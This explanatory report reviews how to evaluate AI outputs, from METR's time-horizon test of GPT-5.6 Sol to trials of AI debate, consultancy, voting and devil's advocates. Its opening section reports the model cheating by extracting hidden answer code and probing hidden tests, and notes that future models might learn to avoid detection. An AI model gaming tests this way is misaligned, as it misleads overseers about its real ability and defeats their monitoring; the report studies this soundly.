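A correct answer key doesn't always settle how to score an unexpected output. METR, which tests AI models' capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

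METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In a hypothetical set of ten runs on long tasks, a model honestly succeeds in three, honestly fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure (3 / 10), 50 per cent if the experimenter discards those runs (3 / 6) and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success (7 / 10). The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so these few decisions can change it a lot. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, which leaves METR little data to constrain the estimate.

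Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, which is what someone who wants to delegate work needs to know. But it understates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means.

Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar ones where it didn't. If it cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, the remaining runs will overstate its ability. Discarding also removed the runs that METR most needed, leaving no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Among the seven responses to contradictory data, this one resembles exclusion.

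METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using prior expectations this way is reasonable when a measurement fails, but it would also make a sudden jump in capability harder to recognise, because results from a model far ahead of the trend wouldn't fit it.

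METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported fairly open misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. These views are consistent. If visible misbehaviour is good evidence that monitoring works, its absence must be evidence against that. But a well-behaved model would also show little misbehaviour, so a reviewer can't tell from a clean record which explanation is right. METR says that telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

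## Trials that show evaluators the opposing case

Repeated model failures led experts in the benchmark audits to reread questions they had already approved. Evaluators rarely get such a reason to recheck their judgments in ordinary work, but a developer can give them one by showing them an argument against the output or against their own belief. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, from a one-sentence instruction to a live debate between two AI systems.

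### Why an opposing case might help

A rater who is sure that Venus is the nearest planet to Earth can easily think of reasons to support that answer, but may never look for reasons why it might be Mercury. An opposing case gives her the alternative and the evidence for it. It can also expose weak claims. If a model's argument relies on a misquoted source, the rater probably won't check it, but an opponent who has read the source can quote the correct line.

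In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with two new instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second instruction, "consider the opposite", reduced the bias in students' ratings, but the first did not. Recchia and colleagues cite this work as a reason for showing some of their participants arguments for both answers.

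A rater can consider the opposite in a few seconds by asking herself whether she would accept an equally good argument for Venus. But the 1984 experiment measured the students' bias and couldn't measure their accuracy, because no one could say whether capital punishment deters crime. A rater who knows no astronomy may also be unable to think of a good case for Mercury, so someone else would have to provide it.

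An AI can argue for almost any answer, which can help evaluators or mislead them. If a developer tells a model to argue against a correct output, the model has to invent objections, and some evaluators will believe them. A trial therefore has to count both the errors evaluators catch and the correct outputs they reject. Other evaluators may read the objections and just restate their own view, as many students did in the Toronto study.

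### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether scientific claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, then took part in either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. Both lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes.

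Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The consultancy results cover all four combinations of a right or wrong judge and a right or wrong AI.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
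| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. When a correct consultant contradicted a judge who was wrong, the judge switched 74.7 per cent of the time. When a wrong consultant contradicted a judge who was right, the judge switched about half the time. But judges were usually right to begin with, so these disagreements produced 71 harmful switches and 62 beneficial ones. In 17 other sessions, a judge dropped a wrong answer even though the consultant was defending it, perhaps because the defence was weak.

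Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (71.1 against 55.9 per cent). About half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points. Sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2 in the paper's text). A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the same difference, but a rough calculation from the number of sessions supports the value in the text.

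The trial doesn't establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more than it helps sceptics. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.13) in an analysis that allowed for each judge taking part in several sessions.

The trial is also weaker evidence than it seems about whether debate can correct strongly held beliefs. In the debate sessions, sceptics were right 62.0 per cent of the time before hearing any arguments, and people with mainstream views 64.2 per cent, so a judge's general attitude to COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether she was wrong about a particular claim. For example, someone who strongly supports masks might wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks.

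Debate improved calibration too. Judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. But 0.231 is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50 per cent.

Two language models classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. In both sets of labels, debaters presented conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of cases and pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7 or 8 per cent. If these labels are right, the debates probably helped more by supplying evidence for the other side than by exposing bad reasoning.

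### Debates about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size.

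Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. The researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. In one pair, about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the US had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

In the debate condition, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy took three turns of up to 100 words, and then answered the specific question again. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned one copy that argued for an assigned statement. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. A third group read a debate but answered a different question on the same subject, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial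 flight or a test flight.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Beneficial switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But the debate group began below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. It started low mostly because only 20 per cent of the erroneous participants chose the true specific statement, as one might expect from the way the researchers wrote the false ones. Both 41.3 and 57.6 per cent are also within the range that 92 people would often reach by guessing.

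Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole improvement. If the 23 people who switched had done so without regard to the truth, nine or ten of them would have moved from a right answer to a wrong one, but only four did. Another 232 people in the same project, who read debates before discussing them in groups, started with an accuracy near 50 per cent. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent (calculated from the published figures). Ten points is therefore probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16.

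The advantage over consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, but by a simple calculation the true difference could range from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 in debate's. Accuracy also improved by 18.8 points more with debate, but partly because the debate group started lower. Participants in the debate condition also earned more, an average of £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy, which may have affected how carefully they worked.

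After consultancy, evaluators' confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, even though their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, their confidence rose from 58 to 68.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The third group was right 58.4 per cent of the time on the new question, which wasn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests in the study), so the result provides essentially no evidence of transfer. The researchers note that this group scored about the same as the people who answered the question under debate. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so there could easily be a real difference between the groups.

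The transfer test was also easy. The debaters had to keep their arguments consistent with the general statements, so when they debated the flight ban, they told readers that the Concorde had carried passengers. Any reader who believed this could work out the answer to the question about the crash.

### Debate mostly prevents harmful switches

In both trials, judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in similar shares of debate and consultancy sessions. The two formats differed mainly in how often judges gave up a right answer. The following shares of all sessions are calculated from the published results.

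| Trial | Set-up | Beneficial switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| | Consultancy | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| | Consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |

A judge who has the right answer always hears someone defend it in a debate, but hears only the case against it in a consultancy where the consultant argues for a wrong answer. So in these trials, judges who were right seem to have benefited from hearing their own side as well as the other one.

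Debate produced no more switches from a wrong answer to the right one than consultancy did. It seems better suited to keeping a persuasive wrong output from misleading an evaluator who is right than to correcting evaluators' mistakes.

### An easy comparison

Harmful switches were common in consultancy partly because the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The main objection to using such consultants as the comparison is that few developers would deploy a model that was wrong so often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person who reviews one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, so the results for consultancy matter in practice.

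This choice affects the result considerably. In the COVID-19 trial, judges sided with a correct consultant in 84 per cent of sessions and rejected a wrong one in 37 per cent. If they responded the same way to a model that was right 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy would be about 70 per cent (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37), the same as after debate. With a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, it would be about 79 per cent.

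Judges might behave differently with a consultant that chose its own answer, for example because its mistakes could be more convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended positions they had already favoured. But even if judges believed every wrong output from the 90 per cent model, they would still be right about 76 per cent of the time.

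Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between the two set-ups, because evaluators in open consultancy can score well by deferring to the model. A developer who already trusted the model enough to defer to it would have little need for an evaluator. A more useful comparison is how many errors evaluators catch in each set-up and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. At the rates in the COVID-19 trial, judges in debates would catch 70 of the errors but reject 269 of the correct outputs. Judges in consultancies would catch 37 errors and reject 145 correct outputs. Judges in debates would therefore catch 33 more errors but reject 124 more correct outputs, or nearly four for each extra error caught. A safety reviewer might accept that tradeoff, but a developer collecting millions of ratings probably wouldn't.

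Debate seems to have helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, at least in this trial, and not just made them more suspicious. If judges in consultancies had rejected extra outputs at random until they had rejected as many correct outputs as judges in debates did, they would have caught about 48 of the 100 errors, well short of the 70 that judges in debates caught.

Earlier trials have the same weakness as these two. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were more accurate and better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, but the researchers ran each consultancy twice, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many errors in an earlier human trial arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant that sincerely believed its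 wrong answer would have less reason to obscure evidence.

Kenton and colleagues did compare debate with open consultancy, but used AI judges. In their version of open debate, one AI chose an answer and a second argued against it. When questions were about a text the judges couldn't see, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both set-ups, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. Judges were less accurate when a consultant chose a wrong answer than when the experimenters assigned it one.

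No trial with human judges appears to have shown that debate beats open consultancy with a current model. In the closest test, by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read arguments for both answers were not reliably more accurate overall and had a worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329). That test used GPT-3.5 and two fixed arguments, so it doesn't show how a full debate between newer models would go. Carro and colleagues used a much newer model but assigned it a side to argue.

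### Arguments for and against in a single reading

A full debate takes a lot of an evaluator's time, and a quicker option is to show her one short argument for each side. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims that people had written to fool readers. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw Wikipedia passages, the third an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, the fourth both passages and an explanation, and the fifth two explanations arguing for opposite verdicts.

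| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy by 21 points on claims where the single explanation was wrong, and lowered it by 14 points on claims where the single explanation was right. They would therefore help overall only if the model were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22 per cent of these claims, which puts the two-sided group's overall accuracy at about 69 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for people who saw one explanation. The loss would be larger with a more accurate model.

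People in the two-sided group most often asked which explanation was more convincing (42 per cent of the reasons they gave). This can fail when the model invents evidence. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, the opposing explanation correctly ranked him fifth, but the supporting one simply stated that he was third, and some people believed it.

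The model sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side. In 27 per cent of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they said that both explanations had supported the same answer, which they then adopted. These failures help evaluators, but a model that is better at following instructions might produce a convincing case for the wrong side every time.

The evidence that two-sided explanations help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones is weaker than the evidence for debate. People shown two-sided explanations caught 56 per cent of the errors. People shown one explanation would have caught about 45 per cent if they had rejected extra outputs at random until they rejected as many correct ones as the two-sided group. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

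People judged claims about as accurately with Wikipedia passages as with two-sided explanations when the model was wrong, and somewhat more accurately when it was right. But they took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a single explanation. Adding an explanation to the passages saved no time and didn't significantly improve accuracy. Reading the sources seems to be the better check, but it may not be practical for a rater who has only a minute or two per output.

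### Showing where a model contradicts itself

Evaluators can sometimes find the case against an output in the output itself. Si and colleagues found that people shown a single explanation most often rejected a wrong one because it contradicted itself (41 per cent of the reasons they gave). For example, GPT-3.5 called false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed it.

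A developer could make such contradictions easier to find by asking a model the same question several times and highlighting where its answers differ. Si and colleagues didn't test this kind of display, and it could flag more correct outputs than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and its repeated answers conflict on 10 per cent of the questions it gets right and 50 per cent of those it gets wrong. The display would then flag 90 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones.

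A flagged output would have a 36 per cent chance of being wrong (50 / 140), compared with 10 per cent for outputs overall. That is a good reason to look more closely, but not to reject the output. The display would also miss the other 50 errors, which the model repeats consistently, and an evaluator might trust those outputs more because they weren't flagged.

Checking also takes time. If investigating a flag takes five minutes, the 140 flags in this example would take nearly 12 hours, with about seven and a half of those spent on correct outputs. Investigating every output at that rate would take 83 hours, so the flags could still be a worthwhile way to decide what to check first.

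### Answering before seeing the output

Another way to keep evaluators considering the alternative is to have them commit to their own answer before they see the model's. When the two differ, the evaluator already has an opposing answer and some reasons for it. She can then use the disagreement to decide what to check, and nobody has to make up an argument for the wrong answer.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4 in a trial with 70 US doctors. The doctors worked through written cases based on real patients, giving possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. The "answer-first" group wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then pasted them into the AI system and revised them. The "AI-first" group could use the system from the start.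 After giving its own view, the system was supposed to list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticise both sets of reasoning. The AI-first group could choose whether to see this comparison.

Doctors who answered first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's output and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw the AI's output first scored 85 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from 82. The AI alone scored 87 per cent in the main analysis.

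The improvement from 75 to 82 per cent may not be entirely due to the AI, because no group of doctors took a second look at their answers without it. The trial also didn't compare doctors who received the same AI advice with and without the list of agreements and disagreements, which the system left out in 10 per cent of the answer-first cases. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who used an unmodified model did not significantly improve. Everett and colleagues suggest that the collaborative design explains the different results, but the doctors in the earlier trial also had less experience with such models.

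Doctors who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, the gap grew to about a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

The trial didn't record how often doctors rejected correct advice. The best available evidence is their score for the final diagnosis and next steps, which was 8.9 points lower in the answer-first group. The AI did better overall than unaided doctors, so some of that gap probably comes from doctors passing over good suggestions because they had already settled on something else. If the AI had been worse than the doctors, their reluctance to change their answers might have helped them.

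Seeing the AI's view also did some harm. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the answer-first cases but fell in 12 (about 8 per cent). The AI-first group may have made similar mistakes, but nobody could count them because that group recorded no answers before seeing the AI's.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it apparently didn't always do so. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of a sample of 29 answer-first cases. When the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answers, only 3 per cent of its lists included all three diagnoses that a doctor in the other group had given for the same case.

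If an evaluator shows a model her answer before it gives its own, the model's answer may be influenced by hers. The model will then contradict her less often, and its agreement will be weaker evidence that she is right. A developer can avoid this by generating the model's answer before the model sees hers, and showing it to her only after she has committed to her own.

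## Trials of discussion and voting among evaluators

Evaluators may already disagree with one another, so a peer as well as an AI can make the case against an evaluator's belief. Procedures that combine several people's judgements might be called *peer-collaboration designs*. In a vote, two raters who are right can outvote one who is wrong. A panel can also give extra weight to its better-informed members, or let members explain their reasons and change each other's minds. These mechanisms need different conditions to work, and a trial that mixes them can't show which one worked.

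### What a vote can do

Suppose three raters judge an output independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With seven such raters, the figure is 71 per cent.

If each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation shows that a majority vote is right 35.2 per cent of the time with three raters and 29 per cent with seven. Voting reinforces the majority view, so a panel does worse than a single rater on questions that most raters tend to get wrong.

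Most sets of questions include both kinds. In a hypothetical set of 100, a rater is right 90 per cent of the time on 60 ordinary questions and 15 per cent of the time on 40 popular misconceptions, such as Venus being the nearest planet. Her overall accuracy is 60 per cent. Three such raters who vote get about 97 per cent of the ordinary questions right but only 6 per cent of the misconceptions, for a total of 61. A very large panel would get every ordinary question right and every misconception wrong, scoring 60, the same as one rater. The panel would also accept a model's corrections of the misconceptions less often than a single rater would.

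A simple vote can waste expertise too. If one rater is right 80 per cent of the time and two others are right 55 per cent of the time, their majority is right 70 per cent of the time, so the panel would do better to let the expert decide. For independent raters, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds of that rater's accuracy. The expert's vote then has a weight of 1.39 and the others 0.20 each, so the other two cannot outvote her. But a developer seldom knows how accurate each rater is on a given kind of question, and usually has to use the raters' stated confidence instead.

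### Votes among people who read the same debate

Carro and colleagues studied both voting and discussion in their project on debates about unfamiliar technology. They simulated the voting using 216 participants who had each judged a debate alone. They later sorted these participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided. In the weighted version, each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, so one person with a confidence of 90 would outvote two with 40 and 30.

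| Rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Weighted vote | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.028), and 65.3 per cent was the highest accuracy human judges reached in the project. But the rise from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent is the change in the same groups' accuracy after a debate, so it mostly reflects the effect of the debate. Weighting the votes changed the result by two groups out of 72, both before and after the debate.

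Voting itself also had only a small benefit. Among the 216 people, 19.9 per cent switched to the right answer and 6.9 per cent to the wrong one, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points. If the members of each group made independent errors, the majority results imply that individual accuracy rose from about 45 to about 58 per cent, which matches that rise. On that estimate, voting lowered the groups' accuracy by about two points before the debate, when most people were wrong, and raised it by about four afterwards. With only 72 groups, the accuracy of the majority votes is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the four-point gain could easily be chance.

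Voting also did little to help groups in which most members started with a false general belief about the technology. The majority in these groups was right 19 per cent of the time before the debate and 42 per cent afterwards. In groups where most members held the true belief, the majority was right 67 per cent of the time before the debate and 83 per cent afterwards.

These judges were more often right when they were more confident. Among people who had read a debate, judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judgements. Weighting judgements by confidence would probably work less well after a consultancy, where people became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

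### Discussion after the debate

In another part of the project, 127 people read a debate, answered on their own, and then entered a chat room in groups of two to four. A researcher opened each chat, posted neutral prompts to get everyone to take part, and closed it after three to ten minutes. Groups didn't have to agree, and each person gave a final answer individually.

Another 105 people each joined a room with two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had given one AI judge the true general belief and the other the false one. Participants in both parts weren't told whether they would be talking to people or AIs.

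| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people: accuracy | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People with people: confidence | 56 | 66 | 71 |
| People with two AIs: accuracy | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| People with two AIs: confidence | 63 | 71 | 76 |

When people talked to each other, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. The group became more confident but no more accurate.

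This was a hard test for discussion, because everyone in a room had read the same debate, few people knew anything else about the subject, and the rules forbade looking anything up. People could point out an argument someone had missed, but they had few new facts to offer. The pairs of students in the Toronto study had a similar problem. Still, a short conversation can sometimes help. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of discussion in small groups improved on the combined judgements of people who hadn't talked.

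In the rooms with two AIs, nine people switched to the right answer during the discussion and six switched to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI judges' accuracy fell from 99 to 88 per cent among those with the true belief and from 33 to 24 per cent among those with the false one.

The two AI judges in each room gave the same answer only about a third of the time. In a vote, the person would have cast the deciding vote in the other two-thirds of cases. A panel like this gives a human evaluator more to read but usually leaves the decision to her.

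### Minorities on panels of AI judges

Discussion can also do harm if people with the right answer give in to a mistaken majority. Carro and colleagues have evidence of this, but it comes entirely from AI judges. Their panels had three or seven members. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In mixed panels, the researchers drew the judges from five models and gave each one a demographic persona, with traits such as religion and political affiliation.

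The researchers wrote either a true or a false general belief into each judge's instructions, so that one side always had a majority of one. The judges read a debate, gave an answer, discussed it for three rounds and answered again.

| Panel | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after discussion | Correct minority judges who gave up their answer | Incorrect minority judges who adopted the right answer |
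|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 50.5% | 50.0% | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 50.9% | 48.1% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, three judges | 59.5% | 63.1% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, seven judges | 58.3% | 64.3% | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, while the reverse was true in mixed panels. This contrast between panel types was statistically clear with seven judges but not with three (p = 0.21). In uniform three-judge panels, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities could also be due to chance.

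There is better evidence that the judges conformed. In uniform panels of three, 25 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 per cent of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent.

Forcing agreement also lowered the panels' accuracy, from 49 to 44 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and 24 went from right to wrong during discussion, so up to two-thirds of those 24 may not have reached a decision.

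Uniform panels that voted without discussion did slightly better. With three judges, a majority vote after the debate was right 53.8 per cent of the time and a weighted vote 55.3 per cent, though neither was significantly more accurate than the panel's vote before the debate. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably change its final accuracy under any procedure.

The mixed panels may have done better because different models have different knowledge. But the researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which mattered. Judges in mixed panels also adopted the false beliefs least fully, and a partly adopted belief should be easier to correct.

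Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for the AI judges given a false belief. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from these judges, the right answer had the higher confidence only 10 to 37 per cent of the time, depending on the procedure. For judges with a true belief, the figure was 83 to 89 per cent. A vote weighted by confidence could therefore give the most weight to answers based on a misconception.

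It isn't clear how much of this applies to people. The AI judges had instructions to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so their switches may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions. Human participants held their own beliefs, and few changed their answers during discussion.

### Groups that receive advice from an AI

Evaluators who work in groups may also see a model's answer before they decide. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups, meant to have three members each. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction by COMPAS, an algorithm that many US states have used. The groups talked in a chat room and had to agree on an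 answer.

Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. Groups gave the same answer as the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When groups overturned a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same.

The similar accuracy of groups and individuals is weak evidence on whether groups judge advice better, because the algorithm was right on only 56.7 per cent of the profiles in the main task. If groups had followed it 10 percentage points more often on every kind of case, they would have gained 5.7 points of accuracy where it was right and lost 4.3 where it was wrong. An experiment of this size would miss the net gain of 1.4 points. With an algorithm that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same habit would have raised their accuracy by 8 points.

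The extra agreement with the algorithm could come from majority voting alone, without discussion making people more deferential. If three people each independently matched the algorithm 65 per cent of the time, their majority would match it 72 per cent of the time. However, the algorithm did influence some discussions. In the chat logs, some people used its prediction as a starting point for their own, and some groups used it to break a tie.

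Chiang and colleagues didn't record people's answers to the main questions before they saw the algorithm's, so nobody can count beneficial and harmful switches. Random assignment was also imperfect because people who waited more than five minutes for partners moved to the individual condition. The two sets of participants had performed about equally well on practice questions, which makes a serious imbalance less likely.

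The researchers also compared groups by how differently their members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in an earlier task. Groups whose members differed more followed the algorithm less but weren't more accurate, so the variety doesn't seem to have made them better at judging its advice.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave individuals advice from panels of AIs in three tasks. People were more accurate with small panels than with a single AI, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made their reliance less appropriate.

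A developer could therefore show evaluators one dissenting output alongside several that agree, though an arranged dissent is not evidence of which side is right.

### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred view whether or not she believes the argument. People are often bad at this. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that dissent is most effective when it is sincere, and that people who play the role can worry about whether the group still accepts them. The second problem doesn't arise when an AI plays the role.

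They tested four versions of the advocate, all based on GPT-3.5, again with groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Each version challenged either the recommendation of a separate AI model or the majority opinion in the group, and either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Participants made an individual prediction, saw the model's recommendation, discussed the case, and made a final prediction. The majority of these final predictions became the group's decision.

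The researchers deliberately gave the groups advice from a flawed model. They trained it on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes. It was right about 48 per cent of such defendants, compared with 66 per cent of defendants overall.

| Advocate's target | Questions at the start only | Takes part throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation | Marginally fewer rejections of correct advice | More appropriate reliance on the AI |
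| The majority opinion | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The advocate that argued against the AI's recommendation throughout the discussion helped mainly with defendants like those in the AI's training data. It helped less with defendants unlike those in the data, where blind trust in the AI would do the most damage. This may be because an advocate that always objects doesn't help a group tell which recommendations deserve an objection.

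The version that only asked questions at the start was designed to argue against the AI, but it made groups slightly more willing to accept good advice. That result was marginal and may not hold up.

People who worked with the most useful version performed best but gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and teamwork. A developer who chose a procedure by asking evaluators which one they liked would probably have rejected that version.

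An advocate might also make it easier for junior members to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of groups with unequal power, a junior participant felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one preferred to save the effort if the outcome would be the same. The interviews can show that people felt supported in disagreeing, but not that their groups made better decisions.

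### Annotators who talk through their disagreements

Developers often ask several annotators to label the same item and then need a single label. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which surveys work on labelling online toxicity, describes some methods that try to resolve disagreement between annotators and others that keep it as useful information about the item.

Discussion is one way to resolve disagreements among evaluators. According to *Judgment Sieve* (2023), earlier work found that even simple procedures that prompt annotators to reflect can settle disagreements, and that live discussion lets them address the exact point in dispute. Success depends on whether the annotators know how to argue, treat each other as collaborators and are well matched as a group.

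Settling a disagreement doesn't necessarily produce a better label. Suppose three annotators label 100 items, agreeing on 70 and splitting two to one on the other 30. They discuss those 30, and in 24 cases the dissenter accepts the majority's label. Full agreement rises from 70 to 94 per cent, but accuracy doesn't change, because every item still has the label that a vote would have given it. Discussion can improve on a vote only when the group rejects its original majority's label.

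That requires somebody to dissent and keep dissenting, which may be uncommon. *DeliData* (2021), a collection of conversations in which groups solve problems together, contains 2,048 remarks labelled as agreement, 111 as disagreement, and only 45 as asking the group to consider the opposite. People can also disagree by proposing another solution, so these numbers understate how often members differed, but they suggest that people seldom say outright that someone else is wrong.

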